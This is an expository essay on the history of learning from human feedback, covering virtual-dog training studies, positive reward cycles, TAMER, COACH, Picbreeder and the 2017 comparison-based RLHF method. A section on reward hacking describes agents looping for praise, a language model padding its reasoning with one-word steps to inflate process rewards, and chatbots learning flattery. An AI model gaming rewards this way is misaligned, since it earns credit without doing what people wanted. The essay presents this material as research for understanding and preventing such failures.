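Both accounts usually predict the same rewards, so the researchers needed a task in which the predictions differ. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk home along a path without entering the garden. The yard was a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started in the bottom-left corner, and the house was in the top right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden.

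Suppose the owner gives one point for each correct step and takes one away for each wrong step. A dog that walks straight home earns four points, and the day ends. But it could also go up, up and right along the path for three points, lose two points going down through the garden, and earn one for stepping out of the garden onto the tile where it began. The dog can repeat this lap indefinitely, earning two points each time. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking home is worth 3.44 points and endless laps are worth about 4.09, so a dog that maximises reward never goes home. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. With a discount factor of 0.5, going home is worth more (1.88 against 1.62), but the dog then gives less weight to later rewards.

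The same points work perfectly well as communication. A learner of this kind begins with every possible policy and asks which one the teacher's feedback fits best:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_t P(f_t \mid s_t, a_t, \pi^*)$$

Here π* is the policy the teacher wants, and f_t is the feedback after action a_t in situation s_t. This grid has 2,592 possible policies. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested a version in which a biscuit, the largest reward, was about 7.4 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. Each biscuit therefore shifts the learner's belief towards policies that include the rewarded step. The learner has no reason to walk in circles, because its objective isn't to collect biscuits.

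In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to "a few delicious treats". Over the six-step lap, 36 of the people gave more reward than punishment in total. When asked, 35 of the 39 said that a dog would prefer such a mix, two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise, to nothing at all.

In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog that seemed to improve over several days, whatever they did. On the last day it walked the lap, and 24 of them still gave it a net reward. The 2019 paper includes the data from both experiments, so it isn't an independent replication, but it adds several new tests. In one, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the lap. People had reduced their rewards by then, and the average total for the lap was no longer clearly above zero, but they still rewarded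 correct steps.

The most informative tests used dogs that really learned. Ho and colleagues assigned 180 people to six learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that treated it as a signal. They ran the experiment three times with different people and slightly different set-ups, and in the third version the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the algorithms that treated reward as a signal. The reward-maximisers often kept collecting praise without entering the house, and the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to do. All six algorithms did learn the task from simulated teachers that gave a large reward only at the house.

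People who saw their dog exploiting the rewards did not reduce them any more than people whose dogs were learning well. This is strong evidence that they weren't designing incentives, or at least weren't doing it competently. It is weaker evidence that they were signalling which actions were correct, because 16 of the 39 people in the first experiment rewarded the dog for being on any path tile, even when it was walking the wrong way. These people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. Some of Sophie's players may have had a similar idea, and rewarded the bowl because it was the right sort of object to be interested in.

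In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues explain why teaching may work better when the learner treats feedback as communication rather than as reward to maximise. They describe Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing this way after the mentor stops reading his work, because he took the praise as information about good writing. A reward-maximiser would gradually stop once the praise ended. A learner like Allen would also cope better with Cobot's users, who gave less feedback as they became satisfied.

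The paper cites Cobot among cases where machines trained by people unlearned their training or picked up unintended behaviour, and calls such results "spectacularly disappointing". Isbell and colleagues viewed their own data more favourably, since Cobot learned the preferences of its most dedicated trainers. Cobot is good evidence that average reward is a poor measure of success with human trainers, but it provides little evidence about reward cycles.

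Learners may share the teachers' view of feedback. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expected a punishment that sent a message but caused the recipient no loss to work as well as one that caused a loss.

The 2019 paper cites Cobot and *Policy Shaping* (2013), which Isbell and Thomaz both co-wrote and which treats feedback as information about actions. It does not cite Thomaz and Breazeal's 2006 experiment. It therefore rediscovered the general finding that people use rewards to tell a learner something, but not the finding that they use rewards to advise on the next action, because Ho and colleagues asked people to respond to a step the dog had just taken and gave them no object to reward, such as an empty bowl.

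### Feedback as communication in alignment research

Some alignment researchers modelled the teacher's intentions mathematically. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person and a robot who share a goal that only the person knows. The person acts pedagogically, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot interprets those actions pragmatically, inferring the goal on the assumption that the person was trying to be informative. Such a robot could see someone reach for a bowl they don't yet need and infer that they want the robot to start on the batter.

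Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a more general framework. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, including options the person could have taken but didn't. A grounding function, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, and the person is more likely to choose options whose behaviour has a higher reward:

$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*)))}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(\psi(c)))}$$

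C is the set of options, c* is the one the person chose, and β measures how reliably they choose the better one. For example, if a person switches off a robot they could have left running, the robot infers that they thought stopping where it was would be better than continuing as planned.

The framework treats reward and punishment differently from ordinary reinforcement learning. A reward stands for what the robot did, and a punishment stands for what the person had expected it to do. Suppose β is 1 and the robot's behaviour is worth 2 to the person. The formula gives a 73% chance of a reward if they expected behaviour worth 1, and a 27% chance if they expected behaviour worth 3. One teacher may therefore reward behaviour that another punishes, and a robot that accounts for their expectations can learn the right lesson from both.

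But if the robot does what the person expected, the formula gives a 50% chance of punishment. That seems wrong for the people who kept rewarding a virtual dog after watching it succeed for seven days. The set of options also leaves out silence, which was by far the most common response to Cobot. Jeon and colleagues recognise that a robot may misjudge an implicit set of options and so learn the wrong reward. Adding a third option, "say nothing", might solve both problems, but researchers would have to find out what people mean by it.

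The framework could also accommodate the feedback on Sophie's empty bowl. The options would be the objects in the kitchen, and choosing one would stand for the behaviour in which Sophie uses it next. Jeon and colleagues do not list this kind of feedback. Their source for reward and punishment is *Policy Shaping*, so they took the idea that a reward is information about behaviour from work by Isbell and Thomaz. However, they apply it only to behaviour the robot has already produced.

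There is also a good argument against reading too much into feedback. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan considered a robot that doesn't know whether a person is deliberately teaching or simply acting. They proved that a literal interpretation is the safer assumption in the kind of shared-goal game they studied. A robot that looks for hints in behaviour that contains none can learn things nobody intended. This matters for Cobot, because some people who hugged it were not trying to teach it.

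Robotics researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to model demonstrations, comparisons and switching a robot off. RLHF for language models fits the formula more narrowly. When the options are two finished pieces of behaviour, the formula reduces to the rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to learn from comparisons, which Jeon and colleagues list as an example. ψ then has no effect, because each option stands for itself. The standard method for language models, as Lambert describes it, also treats a preference as evidence about the two answers shown. It does not model a person who rejects an answer to influence what the system does next.

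Reward cycles do not carry over to the usual form of RLHF, which treats a whole answer as one action and so has no earlier step to return to. It is less clear whether people's use of reward to give advice carries over. A comparison offers no object to reward, such as the empty bowl in Sophie's Kitchen, and chatbot users can already type what they want next. But what they type guides the current conversation, while their ratings may train a later model. A thumbs-up button has much in common with Cobot's "reward" verb. Someone may press it to say that the answer was correct, to ask for more like it, or just to be polite, and most satisfied users may never press it.

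## TAMER: learning a model of the trainer's reward

The designers of Cobot and Sophie fed people's rewards straight into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, designed to maximize reward over time. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone instead developed TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in which an agent learns to predict the reward its trainer would give for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

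### Credit, prediction and choice

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) tested TAMER on Tetris and mountain car. In mountain car, a simulated car in a valley has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. The car chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer has pressed the reward key, the car is already doing something else.

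TAMER handles this delay by dividing each reward among recent actions, according to how likely the trainer is to have meant each one. If an action lasted from b seconds to a seconds before the key press, its share of the credit is

$$c = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

where f is the probability density of a delay of x seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. For the car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose the trainer presses the key exactly as an action ends. That action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The action before it gets a quarter of the credit, and the two before that get three eighths each. Tetris didn't need this calculation, because the agent placed less than one piece a second and trainers could reward each placement separately.

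The credited rewards then serve as labelled examples for an ordinary prediction problem. TAMER describes an action by a list of numbers, f (in Tetris, how the placement changes the board), and predicts its reward as a weighted sum, w · f. When the trainer gives a reward h, TAMER corrects the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

Here α sets the size of the correction. If the trainer gives 1 where TAMER predicted 0.2, the prediction rises for this action and similar ones. If the trainer does nothing, the weights don't change, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied.

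TAMER chooses actions using only the predicted immediate reward, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone reasoned that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who sees a Tetris piece cover a gap can punish the move at once, although the damage may not show until twenty pieces later. An ordinary reinforcement learner would have to work out which of those twenty moves caused it. TAMER also doesn't need to try actions at random. If the trainer keeps punishing one action, that action's predicted reward eventually drops below another's, and the agent tries the other one instead.

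### Tetris and bowling

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and Knox and Stone reported each person's third run, after two practice runs. By the third game of that run, the agents were clearing 65.89 lines per game on average. The best earlier method that also learned move by move reached about 50 lines per game after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first 500.

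TAMER was therefore a very fast way to train a moderately good player. The count of three games excludes the trainers' practice, but a few extra games hardly affect a comparison with thousands. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the agent to play any better. The agents had probably neared the limit of what these trainers could teach through TAMER's simple model.

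In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network, so that an agent could learn from the image on a game's screen. They trained the image-processing layers beforehand without human feedback, then used each piece of the trainer's feedback many times. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers'. By the end, six of the nine trainers had an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the screen image in the same time. People can evidently teach a skill that they can judge better than they can perform, which is one of the main reasons for using RLHF.

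### What TAMER shares with RLHF

TAMER and RLHF both learn a reward model. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, a separate reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high total predicted reward over time. TAMER's agent instead picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without optimising for the long-term total, so its reward model also serves as its policy.

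This lets TAMER learn in far fewer steps and with less computing power. Warnell and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues' method needed about 10 million simulated steps while interacting with people, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand and could run on a laptop. But a TAMER trainer has to teach the task move by move. The agent learns which moves its trainer likes, and can't work out a new route to the goal if something blocks the old one.

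When Knox and Stone added a long-horizon optimiser, the agents often stopped reaching their goals. The cause was how people give reward.

### More praise than punishment

Knox and Stone compared how much reward and punishment trainers gave in several experiments. In Sophie's Kitchen, 16 of the 18 players gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when Sophie usually performed worst. Among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or mountain car, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

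A TAMER agent isn't harmed by this generosity, because it only compares actions. If a trainer gives 3 for a good move and 2 for a poor one, the agent still picks the good one. An agent that adds up future rewards also has to consider how long those rewards will continue.

### Positive circuits

Suppose an agent stands at a junction. One path reaches the goal in three steps, each of which earns a reward of 1, and then the task ends. The other path is a loop on which the trainer's praise averages 0.5 a step. The agent can follow the loop for ever. With discount factor γ, the two choices are worth

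$$\text{goal} = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2, \qquad \text{loop} = 0.5 + 0.5\gamma + 0.5\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that the goal is worth more only when 1 − γ³ > 0.5, that is, when γ is below about 0.79.

| Discount factor | Value of the goal | Value of the loop | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Goal |
| 0.7 | 2.19 | 1.67 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 5.00 | Loop |
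| 0.99 | 2.97 | 50.00 | Loop |

The far-sighted agent plans to keep circling rather than finish after a few laps, because if another lap is worth taking now, it will be worth taking after that lap too. A trainer could try to draw the agent out with a larger reward for finishing, but with γ at 0.99 the reward for the last step would have to be about 49 instead of 1. With γ at 1, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no finite reward for finishing is large enough.

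Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is the same as the positive reward cycle that kept Ho and colleagues' virtual dog from going home. Reinforcement learning researchers had already discussed such loops in the 1990s, in work on extra rewards that programmers add to guide an agent. Knox and Stone linked them to people's tendency to praise, which makes it likely that some loop in any sizeable task will earn more reward than punishment.

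### Experiments on discounting

Knox and Stone found that every earlier project on learning from human reward had discounted future reward unusually heavily. Cobot had a discount factor of 0.7 and Sophie 0.75, whereas researchers who write the reward function themselves rarely choose a value below 0.9. Apparently nobody had noticed the pattern, and Knox and Stone had to email some of the researchers to learn the discount factors they had used.

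In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested whether heavy discounting was necessary. They took the reward models that 19 people had produced while training TAMER on mountain car, and trained a reinforcement learner on each one with various discount factors (γ). With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, in which the car never reached the top. With γ at 0.99, 18 did. The researchers watched five of the cars trained with γ at 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

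These trainers had been teaching agents that maximised only immediate reward, so they might have taught differently if the agents had also counted future reward. In a second experiment, Knox and Stone therefore had people train agents that already used the discount factor being tested. Each person guided a simulated robot through a maze of 30 squares to some water. Knox and Stone assigned people at random to one of five discount factors and analysed the results from 42 people. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot reached the water. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 was very unlikely to be (p = 0.0006).

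Trainers did adapt to some extent. Most of those training agents with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, so the bias towards praise isn't a fixed habit. One trainer with γ at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to reward and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked". But this adaptation was usually not enough to prevent positive circuits. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one, including half of the models from people who had mostly punished.

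### Tasks that never end

In the example above, the goal has a lower value than the loop partly because reaching it ends the praise. In 2013, Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* removed this penalty by making the task continuous. When the robot reached the water, it was returned to the start and could keep earning rewards. With this change, the path to the goal in the example would earn 1 per step forever and the loop 0.5, so the path to the goal would have the higher value at any discount factor below 1. Extra praise for everything would also do no harm, because it would raise the value of both paths equally.

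The experiment largely supported this. With 107 trainers, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. The learning algorithm, VI-TAMER, combined TAMER's reward model with a planner that repeatedly recalculated the long-term value of all 30 squares. It had both main parts of later RLHF systems, a learned model of human reward and a separate long-horizon optimiser, though only in a very small maze.

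Unlike TAMER, the planner also let far-sighted agents learn something about where they were supposed to end up, as well as which moves people liked. When Knox and Stone blocked the shortest route for agents that had learned the task, 9 of the 19 far-sighted agents, with γ at 0.99, found another way to the water, compared with none of those with γ below 0.9.

These results depended on a maze small enough for the planner to evaluate completely. In larger tasks, an agent can usually examine only situations close to its own. When Knox and Stone gave the agent a planner with this limit, it typically needed 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, instead of 70. They argued that the agent stayed in familiar squares because praise had made them look valuable, while distant squares still had a value of zero. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone recommended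 short-sighted learning for practical applications and far-sighted learning in continuous tasks as a direction for research.

### COACH: feedback relative to what the learner already does

TAMER's model assumes that a trainer's reward for an action doesn't depend on how well the agent is currently behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. People had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. For the first two rounds, each dog either walked straight across the green, took a needlessly long way round, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the long way round, and the researchers compared how people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

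| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step in the third |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the long way round | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People therefore tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant, though we might have expected the harshest feedback for dogs that had got worse.

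MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and then following the current policy π, and V is the value of following π from s onward. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the dog nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 1, so the trainer praises the dog for taking it. Once the dog has learned the best route, the middle one has an advantage of −1, so the trainer scolds the dog for taking it. The best route's own advantage shrinks from 2 to 0 as the dog adopts it, which would explain why people praise less as a learner improves.

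COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. Praise makes the recent action more likely and punishment makes it less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. COACH has no reward model and doesn't add up future praise, so an agent can't be drawn into a loop merely because praise would accumulate there.

Because TAMER learns to predict the size of rewards, a reward smaller than predicted can discourage a correct behaviour. This happened when MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still in front of a ball. They gave it many quick rewards, which TAMER added together into a large one. Later the robot stayed still correctly and received a single reward. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so its prediction for staying still fell below its prediction for driving forward, and the robot drove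 off. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have made the robot more likely to stay. COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, while TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies suited COACH.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduced a version of COACH with neural networks, usually called *Deep COACH*. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the original COACH could settle on inferior behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including feedback that follows the advantage function. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

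People don't follow the advantage function exactly. If they did, they would have stopped rewarding the dog that had walked home perfectly for seven days. But if their standards rise even partly as a learner improves, a reward model fitted to scores from the whole of training will be fitted to scores that contradict each other. A person may praise a clumsy answer from an early version of a chatbot and complain about the same answer from a later one. Comparisons between two answers reduce this problem, because the same person judges both at the same time. A later account of comparisons, the regret model, uses a quantity closely related to the advantage.

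### How far this anticipates reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what people wanted. Positive circuits fit this definition. In the mountain car experiment, agents with higher discount factors collected more predicted human reward but drove worse. In a later version of the maze with a pit, a weaker planner reached the water more often than a stronger one when the task ended at the goal. Knox and Stone suspected that the weaker planner was worse at finding the circuits, and wrote that ["failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it"](Knox and Stone).

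The cause can differ from that of other reward hacking, though. Many reward models fail because they give high scores to strange behaviour that no person would have praised. In a positive circuit, the model may correctly predict that the trainer would praise each step. The mistake is treating the sum of the praise as the trainer's goal, which a more accurate reward model wouldn't fix. A chatbot that learns to flatter because users rate flattery highly is a similar problem, since its reward model may also predict the ratings correctly.

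The usual form of RLHF for language models avoids positive circuits by giving one reward for a whole answer. This is close to TAMER's solution, because both methods treat a person's judgement as already accounting for later consequences. That works if the person can foresee them. If the person doesn't foresee that a plan will fail next month, or that a small mistake will spoil the rest of a conversation, the reward will not reflect the problem. A reward model can also favour longer answers, so padding may still increase the reward even though there is no positive circuit.

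A similar loop can occur when developers reward each step of an answer, which they do because a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps were useful. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores the correctness of each reasoning step. They added its scores to a reward for the right final answer. The language model learned to write many short, useless steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one example, it received 0.98 for "Understand pattern" and 0.13 for a step that said "nothing". The rewards totalled 146.42, although a correct final answer was worth only 1. Models trained without the step rewards solved more problems.

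One of their remedies, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, the step that scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and the one that scored 0.13 gets -0.77, so padding no longer increases the total reward. Knox and Stone had rejected the idea of making all rewards negative, because an agent would then seek the nearest way to end the episode, whether it was the water or the pit. Clip is safer in mathematics because a separate check rewards the right final answer.

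Other ways of combining step scores have also caused problems. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many easy steps to raise that average. When the researchers divided the reward by the number of steps, models put the whole solution into a single step. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its worst step, which extra steps can't improve. Its training runs still produced some solutions with one step or none when other parts of the method were badly chosen.

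### What changes when models act over many steps

An AI agent that searches the web, edits files and runs programs is more like the robot in the maze, because it can return to an earlier situation, for example by undoing an edit or rerunning a test. If developers reward each apparently useful action and count later rewards almost fully, finishing the job ends the rewards, just as reaching the water did. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that already give step-by-step rewards for tool use and other tasks with many steps. However, the needless steps it reports come from mathematics, so the risk that agents will learn to repeat circuits of actions is so far mostly an inference from mazes and mathematics problems.

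Developers can avoid the circuits by rewarding only the finished task, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that such a reward is sparse and gives little information about which actions earned it. This problem gets worse as the task gets longer. The continuous maze suggests giving the agent a new task as soon as it finishes the last one and continuing to count rewards across tasks. An agent that took longer than necessary would then delay its next reward. This would help only if finishing tasks earned more reward per step than activity that only looked productive, which the developers would still have to ensure.

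## Learning from pairwise comparisons: from Picbreeder to the 2017 paper on human preferences

People can choose the better of two results without the consistent scale that scoring requires. Designers of picture and animation software were learning from such choices years before alignment researchers adopted them, and found that people soon lose patience with choosing.

### Picbreeder and user fatigue

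In interactive evolution, a computer generates a varied set of designs and a person picks the ones they like. The computer then combines and slightly alters those to produce the next set. The person's choices replace the formula that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm uses to score each design. This helps when nobody can write down what makes a picture attractive.

Picbreeder was a website for breeding pictures this way. Secretan, Beato and colleagues presented it at CHI, a leading HCI conference, in *Picbreeder* (2008). Their longer paper, *Picbreeder* (2011), covers the site's first three years. Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that turns a pixel's position into a colour. The user sees 15 pictures, selects one to 14 of them, and presses a button to get 15 more. Over generations, the algorithm adds functions to the networks, so the pictures can become more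 complex.

Picbreeder users didn't have to score anything or give reasons. Someone trying to breed an insect could notice that one picture looked like a face and pursue that instead. Changing goals did no harm, because Picbreeder never fitted a single function to all of a user's choices.

The main difficulty was fatigue. According to a 2001 survey by Takagi, which Secretan and colleagues cite, one person usually continues for only 10 to 20 generations, often too few to produce anything notable. Picbreeder therefore let people start from pictures that others had published. Secretan and colleagues found that an average published picture had taken about 20 generations in its own session, but 151 including those of its ancestors. Only 2% of the 763 top-rated pictures had needed 20 generations or fewer, but most pictures on the site had a long ancestry, and total generations had a correlation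 of only 0.09 with ratings, so this doesn't show that longer ancestry makes pictures better.

An earlier website, the Living Image Project, pooled everyone's votes on a single set of pictures. The project took 14 months and 8,346 votes to complete 25 generations, and users with different tastes could cancel out each other's choices. Picbreeder avoided this by giving each user a separate branch. A reward model fitted to several people's judgements is more like the Living Image Project, because it combines their tastes into one function.

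Most visitors to Picbreeder only looked at the pictures. By 2010 the site had received over 85,000 visits but had only about 500 registered users, one of whom had published more than 2,500 of its 7,500 pictures. Like Cobot, Picbreeder depended on a few enthusiasts. Other researchers looked for ways to deal with user fatigue that didn't depend on enthusiasm. Pallez, Collard and colleagues, in *Eye-Tracking Evolutionary Algorithm to Minimize User Fatigue in IEC*, added an eye-tracker to reduce the work of evaluating designs. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, paid people for their judgements.

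### Learning an artist's preferences from choices

In interactive evolution, a person has to choose at every generation, but a system that learns to predict those choices can do some of the searching itself. In 2007, Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh described such a system for computer graphics in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data*. An artist who wants a sphere to look metallic normally has to adjust settings such as the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", which interact in ways that are hard to predict. With their tool, the artist picks the better of two images of the sphere. The researchers chose comparisons over numerical ratings partly because people's rating scales drift over time.

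After each choice, the tool updates its estimate of how much the artist would like each possible setting, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then shows her the image it estimates she would like most, next to the one with the highest expected improvement, a measure that favours settings with high or uncertain estimates. The aim is to find a setting she likes, which doesn't require learning her taste in full. If she wants shiny metal, for example, the tool doesn't have to learn which of two dull surfaces she dislikes more.

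Five people tested the tool by searching for a given target among 38 materials. They needed 8.56 clicks on average when the tool used expected improvement. They needed 17.87 when it showed the image with the most uncertain prediction, a common method in active learning, and 18.40 when the images were spread randomly across the possible settings.

The next version produced animated smoke and had 12 settings. Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) report in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* that users found choosing between pairs inefficient and wanted a larger gallery. After some practice, users understood some of the settings well enough to want to control them directly. The researchers therefore showed four animations at a time and let users fix any setting or limit its range. In one experiment, the researchers asked people to find a target animation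 with four unknown settings, and compared different ways of giving feedback.

| Form of feedback | Mean rounds | Mean animations viewed | Mean error in the final settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one animation at a time | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |
| Choosing between two | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Choosing among four | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |

Brochu and colleagues conclude that ratings were worse for both effort and accuracy. Their figures support the claim about effort, but ratings had a slightly lower mean error than pairs, though the difference was small compared with the variation between sessions. People viewed the fewest animations when comparing pairs, and the gallery of four had the lowest error.

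Users typically began to give up after about 20 rounds if they saw no significant improvement. To make better use of those rounds, the researchers had the tool learn from earlier sessions which kinds of smoke people tend to want. In a test where people looked for an animation of their own choice, this reduced the average from 11.25 rounds to 6.5. To check whether people were just settling for what the tool offered, the researchers also asked them how close the result was to what they had imagined. The version that learned from earlier sessions scored higher on this question too. This is better evidence than a question about satisfaction alone, but people answered at the end, when their idea of the smoke might already have changed.

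### Akrour and Wilson: comparing what agents do

Watching an agent's behaviour takes longer than judging a sphere, which an artist can do at a glance. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had people compare whole trajectories, meaning everything an agent did from start to finish. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features a programmer had chosen, such as speed or distance, so their algorithm had to learn only the weights. According to Christiano and colleagues, this work covered small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving).

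Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli asked about short clips instead. They assumed the person has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that is closer to it. Their algorithm estimates the target policy from the answers, and the agent then follows the estimate without separate reinforcement learning. They tested it on simulated answers generated from the same assumption, so their results couldn't show whether real people answer that way.

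### The 2017 method: three processes

Christiano and colleagues used short clips, one neural network as the reward model and another as the policy. One of their tasks was to teach Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to describe in a reward function.

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the robot moves around its simulated world, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's recent behaviour. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trains on the answers collected so far. As the robot improves, its clips show new behaviour for the person to compare, and the new answers improve the reward model.

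The person judges a whole clip, but the robot needs a reward for every step. The reward model links the two by adding up its predicted rewards, r̂, over each clip. It predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where σ¹ and σ² are the clips, and o and a are what the robot observes and does at each step. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on a similar principle, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Brochu and colleagues used a close relative of it based on the normal distribution.

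Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 3 for one clip and 2 for the other. Only the difference of 1 matters, and the formula gives the first clip a probability of e/(e + 1), or 73%, of being preferred. Training adjusts the predictions to make the person's answers as probable as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person could not compare.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, the probability becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. This assumption changes the probability more when the clips are very different.

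| Difference in summed reward | Bradley–Terry probability | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95% |

Someone who presses the wrong key may choose a clip of the robot lying on its back over one of a perfect flip. The uncorrected formula treats such an answer as almost impossible, so fitting it could distort the reward model's other predictions. With the correction, the probability of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, and a single mistake has much less influence. But the formula uses the same error rate for everyone throughout training, so it cannot represent a labeller who becomes careless after many comparisons.

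The system trains an ensemble, usually of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. It puts their predictions on the same scale and averages them to get the robot's reward. To choose its questions, the system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the models disagree most.

Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Brochu's users had gained almost nothing from seeing the most uncertain image, and adding uncertain images to CueFlik's display had not significantly improved people's rules. These results suggest that a learner's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to which questions are worth asking a person.

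### What the agents learned

In the main experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compared clips, taking 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. For eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task, or roughly 35 to 60 minutes of work, trained agents nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. For seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Across the experiments, the human time ranged from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

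The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In most games, people's comparisons were about as useful as, or slightly less useful than, those of an oracle, in this case a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

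Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, as well as those for two of the eight standard robotics tasks. The evidence that non-experts can teach with this method therefore comes from the other six robotics tasks and the Atari games. Each robotics result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so it gives little idea of how much results would vary between contractors.

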